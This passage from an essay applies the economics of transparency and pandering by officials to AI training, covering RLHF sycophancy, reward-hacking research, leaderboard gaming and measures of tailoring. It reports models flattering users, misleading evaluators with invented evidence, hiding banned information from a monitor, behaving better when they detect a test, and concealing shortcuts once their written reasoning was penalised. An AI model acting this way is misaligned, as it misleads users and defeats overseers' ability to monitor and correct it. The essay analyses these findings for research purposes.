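Governments can limit this harm by releasing the papers later. In Sweden, according to Prat, citizens have no right to information about a decision until the government has carried it out. Officials then release the working papers and recommendations behind it. By then voters may be starting to see the results and can compare them with the advice. But a large health reform may take years to show results, so if its papers come out the day it takes effect, voters will still have to judge the advisers by how sensible the plan looks.

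Delay can also prevent misunderstanding. George Mason, a delegate to the American Constitutional Convention, called its secrecy "a proper precaution" because people might misjudge parts of the unfinished plan that would look very different in the complete one. His worry is closer to Nguyen's than to Prat's, since he feared that the public would misread the drafts, regardless of what it thought of the delegates' abilities.

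The delay needed depends on what officials have to lose. The Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after five years, yet publication still seems to have changed how members spoke, especially newcomers. Five years gives little protection to people with most of their careers ahead of them. But a delay long enough to protect them would also protect corrupt officials until the money was gone and voters could no longer remove them. People harmed by a decision would also be unable to challenge the reasons for it before it took effect. These problems are smaller if an auditor can read the papers immediately.

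### Showing the papers to experts only

Reviewers who know the subject can follow reasons that the public can't. In Nguyen's example, a philosophy department sends samples of its students' work to another department for assessment. This should catch a department that falls below its field's standards. But it won't reassure a legislator who suspects that all philosophy is worthless, and it may miss a bias that the whole field shares, like the one in hiring.

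Reviewers may also go easy on the people they review. Regulators, for example, sometimes hope to get a well-paid job later in the industry they regulate. The public can't follow the regulators' reasons any better than the industry's, so it must either trust the regulators or make them explain themselves in simple terms, and the original problem returns.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggests that the public can sometimes check experts indirectly. We can see that bridges stay up, so we have grounds to trust the engineers who build them. The engineers trust materials scientists, who in turn trust certain physicists. We may be able to identify reliable fields this way, but we get little warning of corruption, because a reliable field can still contain dishonest people.

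Expert review also does not solve the reputational problem. If all of the fund manager's clients were professional investors, they would still see a bold change in her portfolio as a sign of talent, and she would still be tempted to make one when her own evidence pointed against it. The pressure may even be greater, because expert reviewers are often the people whose opinions matter most to a person's career.

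### Judging the result without watching the work

Voters may do best if they can see an official's choice and its outcome but not her effort. *Motivating Careerists* models an official who knows whether a reform is good and decides whether to adopt it, then how much effort to put into it. A bad reform always fails, and a good one is more likely to succeed if she works harder. Congruent officials want reforms to succeed, as the public does, while the others dislike any reform.

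Suppose half of reforms are good and a quarter of officials are congruent. A successful reform is worth 1 to the public and a failed one costs it 1. Congruent officials share these gains and losses, while any reform costs the others 1. Officials value keeping their jobs at 6, and it would cost them 5 in effort to make sure that a good reform succeeds. By the paper's formulas, the results are:

| What voters see | What officials do | Average value to the public |
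|---|---|---|
| The choice | All adopt the reform, good or bad, and only congruent officials with a good one do any work on it | −0.95 |
| The choice and the result | All adopt only good reforms; congruent officials succeed 80 per cent of the time and the others 60 | 0.15 |
| The choice, the result and the effort (best case) | Only congruent officials adopt good reforms, and they always succeed | 0.125 |
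| The choice, the result and the effort (worst case) | All adopt the reform, good or bad, and put the same small effort into it | −0.8 |

When voters see results but not effort, they keep officials whose reforms succeed, because congruent officials succeed more often. Officials who dislike reform then have a reason to make good reforms work. If voters could also see effort, they would forgive an official who worked hard but was unlucky, because her effort would already have shown that she was congruent. Voters can't commit in advance to punishing her for the failure, so her career would depend on looking diligent rather than on the result.

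Full openness can still be better. If half of officials were congruent, its best case would be worth 0.25 to the public, compared with 0.2 when effort is hidden. Voters also learn more from it about whom to keep. In the example, an official who dislikes reform keeps her job 30 per cent of the time when effort is hidden, and never in the best case of full openness.

Another drawback of the hidden arrangement is that voters replace every official who keeps the status quo, even though these officials are always right to keep it. If voters kept them in office, officials who dislike reform could reject good reforms without risk. A rule that hides how officials carry out a reform could also hide bribes or favouritism in its contracts, which the model leaves out.

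The paper applies the argument to local officials in China, who often launch showy reforms to win promotion. They usually move on within three years, before anyone can tell whether the reforms have worked. The political scientist Jessica Teets proposed judging officials on both their efforts and the long-term results. *Motivating Careerists* argues that the government probably could not keep to such a rule, because it would be reluctant to punish a loyal, hard-working official for bad luck.

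### Taking away the safe choice

Officials may also avoid finding out what the right decision is. Liu's *Constraining to Motivate* studies an official who chooses among the status quo, a moderate reform and a radical one. She can investigate which is right, but this takes effort. Voters see only her choice, and they know that some officials always prefer the status quo. An official who chooses it looks biased and loses her job, so the moderate reform is the safe choice even if she hasn't investigated.

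Suppose the moderate reform is right 60 per cent of the time, and the status quo and the radical reform 20 per cent each. Choosing the moderate reform does harm of 1 if the status quo was right and 4 if the radical reform was. The official values keeping her job at 2 and cares about the harm as much as the public does.

An insulated official would gain 1 on average from investigating (0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 4). An elected one would gain only 0.8, because she wouldn't risk choosing the status quo even if she learned that it was right. If investigating costs 1.1, neither will do it.

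Now suppose the law rules out the status quo. The moderate reform becomes the most cautious choice available, so officials who dislike change will choose it, and voters can credibly replace anyone who does. An official who discovers that the radical reform is right can avoid a harm of 4 and keep her job. Investigating is therefore worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to her, and she does it. She won't choose the radical reform without investigating, because it would be wrong four times in five.

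The restriction works only if it makes the moderate reform an unsafe choice for officials. If the radical reform were banned, the moderate reform would still be safe, and nobody would investigate. Even banning the status quo might have no effect, because in another equilibrium voters keep officials who choose the moderate reform and nobody investigates. In that equilibrium, the public in this example is no worse off than if officials had all three options.

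Liu suggests that China's pilot reform zones worked partly in this way, because local officials could not leave things as they were. Location, investment and support from the central government also mattered, so the zones' success is not a clean test of the theory.

In the equilibrium where officials investigate, the ban makes bias easier to detect, since only officials who share the public's aims choose the radical reform. But voters also replace well-meaning officials who find that this reform is wrong, which happens four times in five, and nobody can keep the status quo when it is the right choice. The ban also gives power to whoever decides which options to remove. A minister with a private interest in one reform could remove the alternatives, and the public would learn nothing about the minister's motives from the official's choice. The public would need to see the minister's reasons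 for the ban as well as the official's decision.

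## AI training in which raters see answers but not results

Companies that build AI chatbots also have to judge advice before anyone knows how it will turn out. A chatbot runs on a language model, a system that first learns to predict text and then learns to imitate examples of good answers. Many developers add a third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works roughly like this:

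1. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices and gives every answer a score.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers.

The raters may be paid workers, ordinary users or other AI models standing in for people.

In the theory's terms, the rater is the principal and the chatbot is the agent. The rater sees the action (the answer) but seldom its consequence. If the chatbot recommends a mortgage, nobody will know for years whether it was a good one. Prat found that a principal who never sees results is better off not seeing the action either, but the rater has only the answer to judge.

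People can learn to discount a bad adviser if they see the correct answers. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the correct answer each time and quickly learned how much to rely on an AI system's advice. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in real life, and slow to arrive for financial, dietary or career advice.

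The main worry is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter a user beyond what the evidence warrants.

### A rater with an opinion

Suppose a rater thinks a claim is 70 per cent likely to be true, but the system has evidence against it from a source that is right 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the claim is now only 37 per cent likely to be true (0.14 / 0.38). A rater who knew about the evidence and trusted it would want the system to say the claim is probably false.

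A rater who sees answers but not results scores each answer by how likely she thought it was beforehand. An answer that agrees with her gets 0.7 and one that contradicts her gets 0.3, so training pushes the system to agree. A system that always agreed with her would be right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one that followed its evidence.

Now suppose the developer scores a share h of answers on how they turned out, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Honesty then earns 0.63 on average when the developer checks and 0.3 when the rater judges, while agreement earns 0.37 and 0.7. Honesty pays only if

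0.63h + 0.3(1 − h) > 0.37h + 0.7(1 − h)

which means that h must be above about 0.60. The developer would have to check three answers in five. If the rater always chose the answer she thought more likely, giving it 1 and the other 0, the developer would have to check almost four in five. Better evidence or a less confident rater makes honesty easier to reward. With evidence that is right 95 per cent of the time, checking about a third of answers is enough, and with a rater who is only 55 per cent sure of the claim, about a sixth.

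This assumes that the developer checks answers at random. In practice, a computer can easily check arithmetic or code, but advice about a quarrel with a sister is hard to check. If the system can tell the two kinds of question apart, training can make it honest only when its answers are easy to check, and agreeable otherwise.

### Agreement without a wish to please

Officials pander because they want voters to keep them in office, but a chatbot can pander without wanting a reputation or anything else. Training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers raters liked, so if raters liked agreement, it will agree more.

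Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the steps. Reward models commonly assume that the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correct one 70 per cent of the time, the agreeing answer's score must be higher by 0.85. In an idealised version of the third step, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

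e^(β × 0.85)

where β measures how hard training pushes the system towards high scores. Suppose the system originally agreed with the false claim half the time. If β is 1, it will agree 70 per cent of the time, and if β is 3, it will agree 93 per cent of the time. So a moderate bias in the raters can become a very strong one in the system. The effect is much smaller if the system was already confident of the right answer. If it had originally agreed only once in a hundred times, a β of 3 would raise that to 11 in a hundred.

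In the camera case, pandering was limited because voters noticed that the popular choice had become a sign of mediocrity and stopped rewarding it. These steps have no similar limit, because a reward model keeps giving the same scores unless the developer retrains it.

However, a developer writes the scoring rule and can change it, so she is more like the principal in Holmström's 1979 model than the voters. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs is to subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that endorse them. Such answers are hard to detect because people often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief by what it leaves out.

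Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the score into five parts, including one for factual correctness and one for resisting pressure from the user. This reduced sycophancy in all five models they tried. On a separate test with a kind of pressure not used in training, sycophancy fell by up to 17 percentage points.

### What raters reward

Real raters do not always prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed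 with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the bias in three collections of human comparisons. They measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from paid workers, 8.6 in one from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 in one designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

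The most worrying gap was 23.4 points, in Chatbot Arena, for moral and interpersonal claims that Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automated grader judged invalid. For the same kind of claims, the gap was 3.4 points among the paid workers and −2.3 in the third collection. The difference may arise because Chatbot Arena's users rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such raters will reward agreement more than independent raters would, because a person who shares the mistake in the question can't recognise a good correction. The comparison is only weak support for the conjecture, because the three collections also differ in who took part and what they asked about.

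Replacing people with AI raters doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users, even on facts. For each of 20 such values, the researchers then trained a small model once on instructions that stressed the value and once on instructions that stressed its opposite. Training on the values produced inappropriate agreement 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for training on their opposites. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

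Raters may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three families of models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They tested whether the models abandoned correct answers when users objected, echoed users' opinions, and flattered users who asked for advice. Most of the sycophancy was already present once the models had learned to imitate example answers. Training on preferences increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

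This fits Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which training on preferences can raise or lower agreement depending on what raters reward. But it undermines any account in which raters are the whole explanation. The evidence is limited because the models were small and many of the example answers came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so raters may have influenced the small models indirectly.

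Yang and colleagues also report that, in one family of models, the rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 82 to 94 per cent during the last stage of training, which rewarded answers a computer could verify. Checking answers to some questions and rewarding the correct ones evidently doesn't guarantee candour on others.

### Answers that look right

Raters can also misjudge answers when they have no opinion for the system to flatter. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training raised the share of answers they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct.

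The evaluators became worse at judging answers after the training. In one version of the reading test, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. Their overall error rate rose from 43 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. The trained models invented supporting evidence, or wrote programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try but failed harder ones.

These models resemble Prat's fund manager, who imitated the signs of talent, more than the official who followed public opinion. To mimic evaluators' habits, Wen and colleagues trained the programming model to pass only the two easiest tests for each problem, so the result shows what happens if a reward model learns those shortcuts. The models were also much weaker than current ones.

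Fabricated references work in the same way. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone must check the references to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that training on preferences skips this laborious step.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

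OpenAI had added a new signal to the model's training, based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users who click thumbs-up have just read the answer and usually wrote the question, so they are in a similar position to the rater with an opinion.

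The tests before the release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when users' reactions were good.

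OpenAI's account is stronger evidence that users' approval was a poor indicator of the problem than that it caused the problem. The update combined several changes, including some to how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### Users' taste for agreement

Users' approval matters beyond training, because companies compete for users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total, the first about invented disputes and the second about conflicts from participants' own lives. In each, some participants got advice from a model that took their side and others from one that didn't.

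In both experiments, people rated the agreeable model's answers about 9 per cent higher and trusted the model more. Those who discussed their own conflicts with it were 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends, than those who talked to the other model. Raters with these preferences would reward an adviser for making people worse at resolving conflicts.

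The comparison between models and human advisers is less certain. Most of the human advice came from Reddit, and Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that people tend to be argumentative there. They compared AI and human advisers under the same conditions. Participants could win £97 in a lottery and had to decide how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody.

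The chatbot affirmed the participant's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers, and participants rated it as more rational and trustworthy. But the average donation was £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. When it advised participants, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as human advisers did. This may be pandering, but it may also be good advice, because the participant decides how much to give away and the model's own choice is not the right answer.

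In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann tested more broadly whether agreeable advice distorts decisions. They had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and what would happen to the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to a chatbot, talked to a version instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without help.

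The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet the choices of participants who started on opposite sides moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected them to move apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot.

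This is probably because the chatbot also gave participants useful information, including points they had overlooked. Talking to it made them somewhat more accurate on questions with a right answer. A biased adviser can therefore be better than none, although an unbiased one with the same knowledge might be better still.

Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared an agreeable model with one that wasn't. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users may like the current level of agreement without wanting more of it. If so, training on users' approval would tend to keep chatbots about as agreeable as they are now, rather than making them steadily more agreeable.

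Cheng and colleagues asked people about quarrels, where the information usually comes from only one side, and recorded what they said they intended to do. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly set problems on which a chatbot had something to teach, and recorded real choices. Agreement may do more harm in quarrels than on such problems.

### Rating the result instead

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to show raters how advice turned out. Raters who can't see this have to predict it, and the advice itself can distort their predictions. For example, if a shop's chatbot falsely tells a customer that a television has the 8K resolution she wants, she will be pleased with the chatbot until the television arrives and she finds that it doesn't.

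Liang and colleagues used two methods to train chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing both the customer and the rater. In the first, the rater judged the conversation as soon as it ended. In the second, the rater judged the advice only after the simulated customer had decided whether to buy and, if they bought, had learned whether the product met their requirement.

They then tested the chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. They scored each purchase from −1, for a product that didn't meet the person's requirement, to 1, for the cheapest one that did. Buying nothing scored 0.

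| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64 per cent | 23 per cent |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. People who used the first chatbot would have done better, on average, if they had bought nothing.

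People who bought nothing never found out whether they had missed a suitable product. An adviser could therefore avoid being checked by discouraging purchases, like the analyst who advises against a start-up. The second chatbot can't have done this very often, because its average score was well above zero.

The simulation works because a shopper's requirement is easy to state and the result is easy to look up. Simulating the results of career advice would be much harder, and Liang and colleagues accept that more complicated situations would need better methods. They also argue that the simulated results don't have to be perfectly accurate. The simulation doesn't use the conversation to determine what a product is like, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

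Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, that rewarding results also has dangers. A system whose reward depends on what happens later may learn to reach the rewarded result by steps that its overseers would have forbidden had they understood them.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject each one based on the rewritten text. They built the data so that using nationality improved the score, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. When they rewarded the model for the final decision, it learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, which the monitor did not detect. Given two applications that were identical except for nationality, the model described the English applicant's finances less favourably than the Welsh applicant's.

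MONA avoids this by rewarding each step only for how good an overseer thinks it is at the time, including how useful she expects it to be later. The model trained this way did not use nationality. Farquhar and colleagues then had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and scored each summary by how well that decision turned out. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries.

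They cite Liang and colleagues' method and argue that rewarding foresight, and dealing with sycophancy by other means, will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. The weight this warning deserves depends on whether the measure of results captures everything the overseer cares about. In the shopping experiment it more or less did, because customers only wanted a cheap product that met their requirement. In the loan experiment, the measure rewarded what the overseers had banned. The overseers, like Fox and Van Weelden's cautious public, would have preferred a decision less likely to score as correct.

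But an overseer who rewards whatever looks good to her is acting like the rater in the worked example. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step. MONA may also reduce performance, since a system rewarded only for steps its overseers can appreciate won't discover good strategies that they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems. For the most capable future ones, they would combine it with methods that help overseers judge answers, and would make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

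## Whether publishing AI behaviour would increase tailoring

Raters usually judge an AI system's answers in private, for the company that trains it. Outsiders also judge AI systems, using public rankings, companies' reports on how their systems behave, and sometimes the reasoning a system writes out before it answers. If being watched can make an official pander, publishing more of this material might make AI systems tailor the substance of their answers to whoever seems to be asking.

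Tailoring and pandering can come apart. A system that tells everyone the popular view panders without tailoring, while one that tells each user he is right does both. The effect of publication depends on who is judging and what they can see:

| | Public rankings | Reports on behaviour | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Anyone who visits the site | Customers, journalists, governments | Mostly the developer, sometimes users |
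| What they see | Two answers, but rarely how the advice turned out | Average scores and written promises | The steps behind an answer, and sometimes whether it passed a test |
| Whether their verdict matters | It affects sales, and often training | It affects sales, and training if developers train for the test | It affects training only if the developer lets it |
| One audience or many | Many, each seeing answers to their own questions | Many, all seeing the same figures | Usually one |

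### Votes from strangers

On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking* that such rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity and funding companies get, and ultimately their revenue.

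Chatbot Arena voters see only the answers to their own questions, so they can't tell whether a system would have told someone else the opposite. In the votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59 per cent of the time.

Suppose voters are evenly divided over a claim, and a rival system always gives a balanced answer. A system that always supports the claim will win 59 per cent of votes from believers and 41 per cent from doubters, so it gains nothing overall. A system that agrees with whoever is asking will win 59 per cent from both groups, which is worth about 60 rating points. A real system would probably gain less, because many questions don't express an opinion. Agreeable answers may also win for other reasons, such as being right.

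Still, 60 points is a lot on this scale. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two versions of one model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Nine other models scored between them.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Part of the advantage is luck. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, they scored 1,069 and 1,052. With a typical margin of error of 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Versions that really differ give a company more to choose from, and it will pick the one that suits voters best.

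Companies can also train their models on the site's data. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of this data in a model's training from 0 to 70 per cent lifted its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on questions like those that visitors ask. The extra data helped little on other tasks. Getting better at answering the questions people ask is partly a real improvement, but such a narrow gain suggests that the model was also learning voters' tastes. Several members of Singh's team work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues note that the extent of the problems is disputed. The findings describe the site's rules as of April 2025.

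*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, Meta went further than choosing a favourite and did the tailoring itself, by giving each set of judges the model most likely to please them.

Voters also seem to reward presentation. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. An answer with distinctly more bold text than its rival had 11 per cent better odds of winning, and one with a distinctly more varied vocabulary had 17 per cent better odds. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, they would win about 53 and 54 per cent of the time respectively. Adjusting the rankings for style and length moved 36 of the 116 models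 by at least ten places.

A developer who responds by using more bold text isn't tailoring, because the change is the same for all voters. It may not be pandering either, since the adjusted rankings matched independent tests of ability no better than the raw ones. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings.

Competition for votes could also make all systems alike, as concern for their reputations can do to fund managers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models how developers divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding to win more votes. Developers with similar strengths end up with similar models, but those with different strengths may specialise. Data from LMArena suggest that developers improve fastest where they lag behind, yet keep their particular strengths. This is some reassurance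 that systems will keep different skills, but they could still flatter their users equally.

All these incentives would weaken if buyers distrusted the rankings. In a small interview study, *The Trust Paradox* (2026), seven of eight computer scientists knew that companies game benchmarks. But people outside the field also choose models by rank, and they may not know this.

### Test scores and promises

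Companies also report on their own systems, usually in a system card published with a new model. Political bias has become a prominent subject. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That October, OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions that raised each topic in several ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test that pairs requests from opposite political sides and compares how well a model handles each.

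These tests should discourage tailoring, at least on the subjects they cover. OpenAI marks a system down for amplifying the political slant of a question, so a system that agreed with liberals and conservatives in turn would score badly.

But tests of whether an AI system treats both parties alike may encourage another distortion. If the evidence on a question strongly favours one party's position, a system that reports this will look partisan to an official who already suspects bias and sees only that it treated the two sides differently. Morris's social scientist had the same problem, because a prejudiced adviser would have given the same advice. The developer's safest course is to make the system equally sympathetic to both sides, whatever the evidence. All users would then get the same, less informative answer. A test that also scored accuracy would reduce this danger, though only on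 questions with an agreed answer.

Some companies also publish specifications of how their systems should behave, which outsiders can check conduct against even when they can't see results. Precise specifications work best, because it is easier to check a promise to give every user the same medical facts than a promise to be balanced. The company also chooses which tests to run and report, so a good score may reflect training for the test, much as the hospital cut its waiting list by favouring certain procedures.

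A system may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempted Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026, to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it).

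This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if they hold more widely, a published score will describe how a system treats testers, not its other audiences. Fable 5.2 also looked almost perfectly honest on most of peralice's other tasks. In some cases marked as cheating, peralice at first suspected a grading error because the model's account of its work was convincing, but a closer look showed that the account didn't match the code.

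### Written reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, or use another model to check it, partly to catch shortcuts such as writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem.

A mistake at Google showed what can happen when such reading affects training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any product. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model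 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end. The model mentioned 89 of the 100 at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end, so the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A reader who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the model was behaving slightly better, and one who counted suspicious words would have thought it was behaving much better.

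In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The effect may be smaller in other companies' models because, according to Cheng, Google's are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

The finding resembles what happened at the Federal Reserve, where members spoke against the chairman less often once they knew about the transcripts. But unlike a fund manager's clients, a developer can read the record without counting it in the score. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in that record.

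Publishing an AI's reasoning could make it harder for the developer to keep that reasoning from affecting the training score. Users who read it may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down partly because of what it says. If the developer trains on those clicks, the reasoning will affect the score even though nobody decided that it should.

### Asking the same question twice

The case for publication is that outsiders can test an AI system for tailoring in a way they can't test an official. Nobody could tell from Earl Warren's 1950 proposal for a loyalty oath what he privately believed, or see what he would have proposed to a calmer electorate. But anyone can ask a chatbot the same question as a believer and then as a sceptic. If the answers differ in substance and neither version of the question contained new evidence, the system has tailored at least one of them. The tester doesn't need to know which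 answer is true or wait to see how the advice turns out.

Officials who address several audiences can rely on those audiences not to compare what they are told. The senators who described their immigration votes differently to each side were writing to people who would probably never see each other's letters. An AI system has far more users, and any of them can post an answer online. If users published whole answers with the questions, instead of only a score, tailoring would become easier to detect as the audience grew.

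Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *Pander Score*. They started with 349 claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers substantially more anxious. For each claim, other AI models wrote 32 questions or requests, some sounding convinced and others doubtful. The researchers put these to 18 AI systems. Two more models judged how confident each user and each answer sounded about the claim, by estimating what someone who wrote those words would pay for a bet that the claim is true. The researchers discarded cases where the two judges disagreed widely or the user had offered real evidence.

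The score comes from a straight line fitted for each claim:

log-odds of the answer's confidence = a + b × log-odds of the user's confidence

The constant a accounts for how plausible the system rates the claim in general. The slope b measures how much its answer changes with the user's opinion, and the Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. A system whose answers don't change with the user's opinion scores 0.

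These were the scores of six flagship models in August 2026:

| | When the user asked a question | When the user set a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

Suppose GLM-5.2 would give a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true if the user seemed neutral. By the formula, it will sound about 65 per cent confident in the claim to a user who seems 90 per cent sure it is true, and about 35 per cent confident to one who seems 90 per cent sure it is false. If these users ask it to write something that assumes their view, the figures become 82 and 18 per cent.

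All 18 systems did worse on tasks. Going along with a request is often right, for example when a student needs talking points for one side of a debate. Botas and colleagues therefore counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, such as when a doctor asks for a report justifying a patient's discharge on the grounds that the symptoms show no serious risk. A system can write the report and still say it doubts the premise.

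Claude Fable 5's near-zero score in conversation suggests that a company can sell a popular system that doesn't agree with everyone. It doesn't show that publishing the scores helped, because the model came out first.

Each test in the Pander Score is a single exchange, with no record of who the user is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Earlier conversation that showed a personality also raised it, even when the personality was not the user's. A tester with a new account may therefore see less tailoring than people whose chatbot remembers them. To detect that tailoring, testers would need accounts with long and different histories, or users willing to share their own.

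A stubborn system would also score well, as Botas and colleagues acknowledge, because it wouldn't follow the user even when the user had a good argument. And since the claims, questions and software are public, a developer could train for this test, as others have for LMArena.

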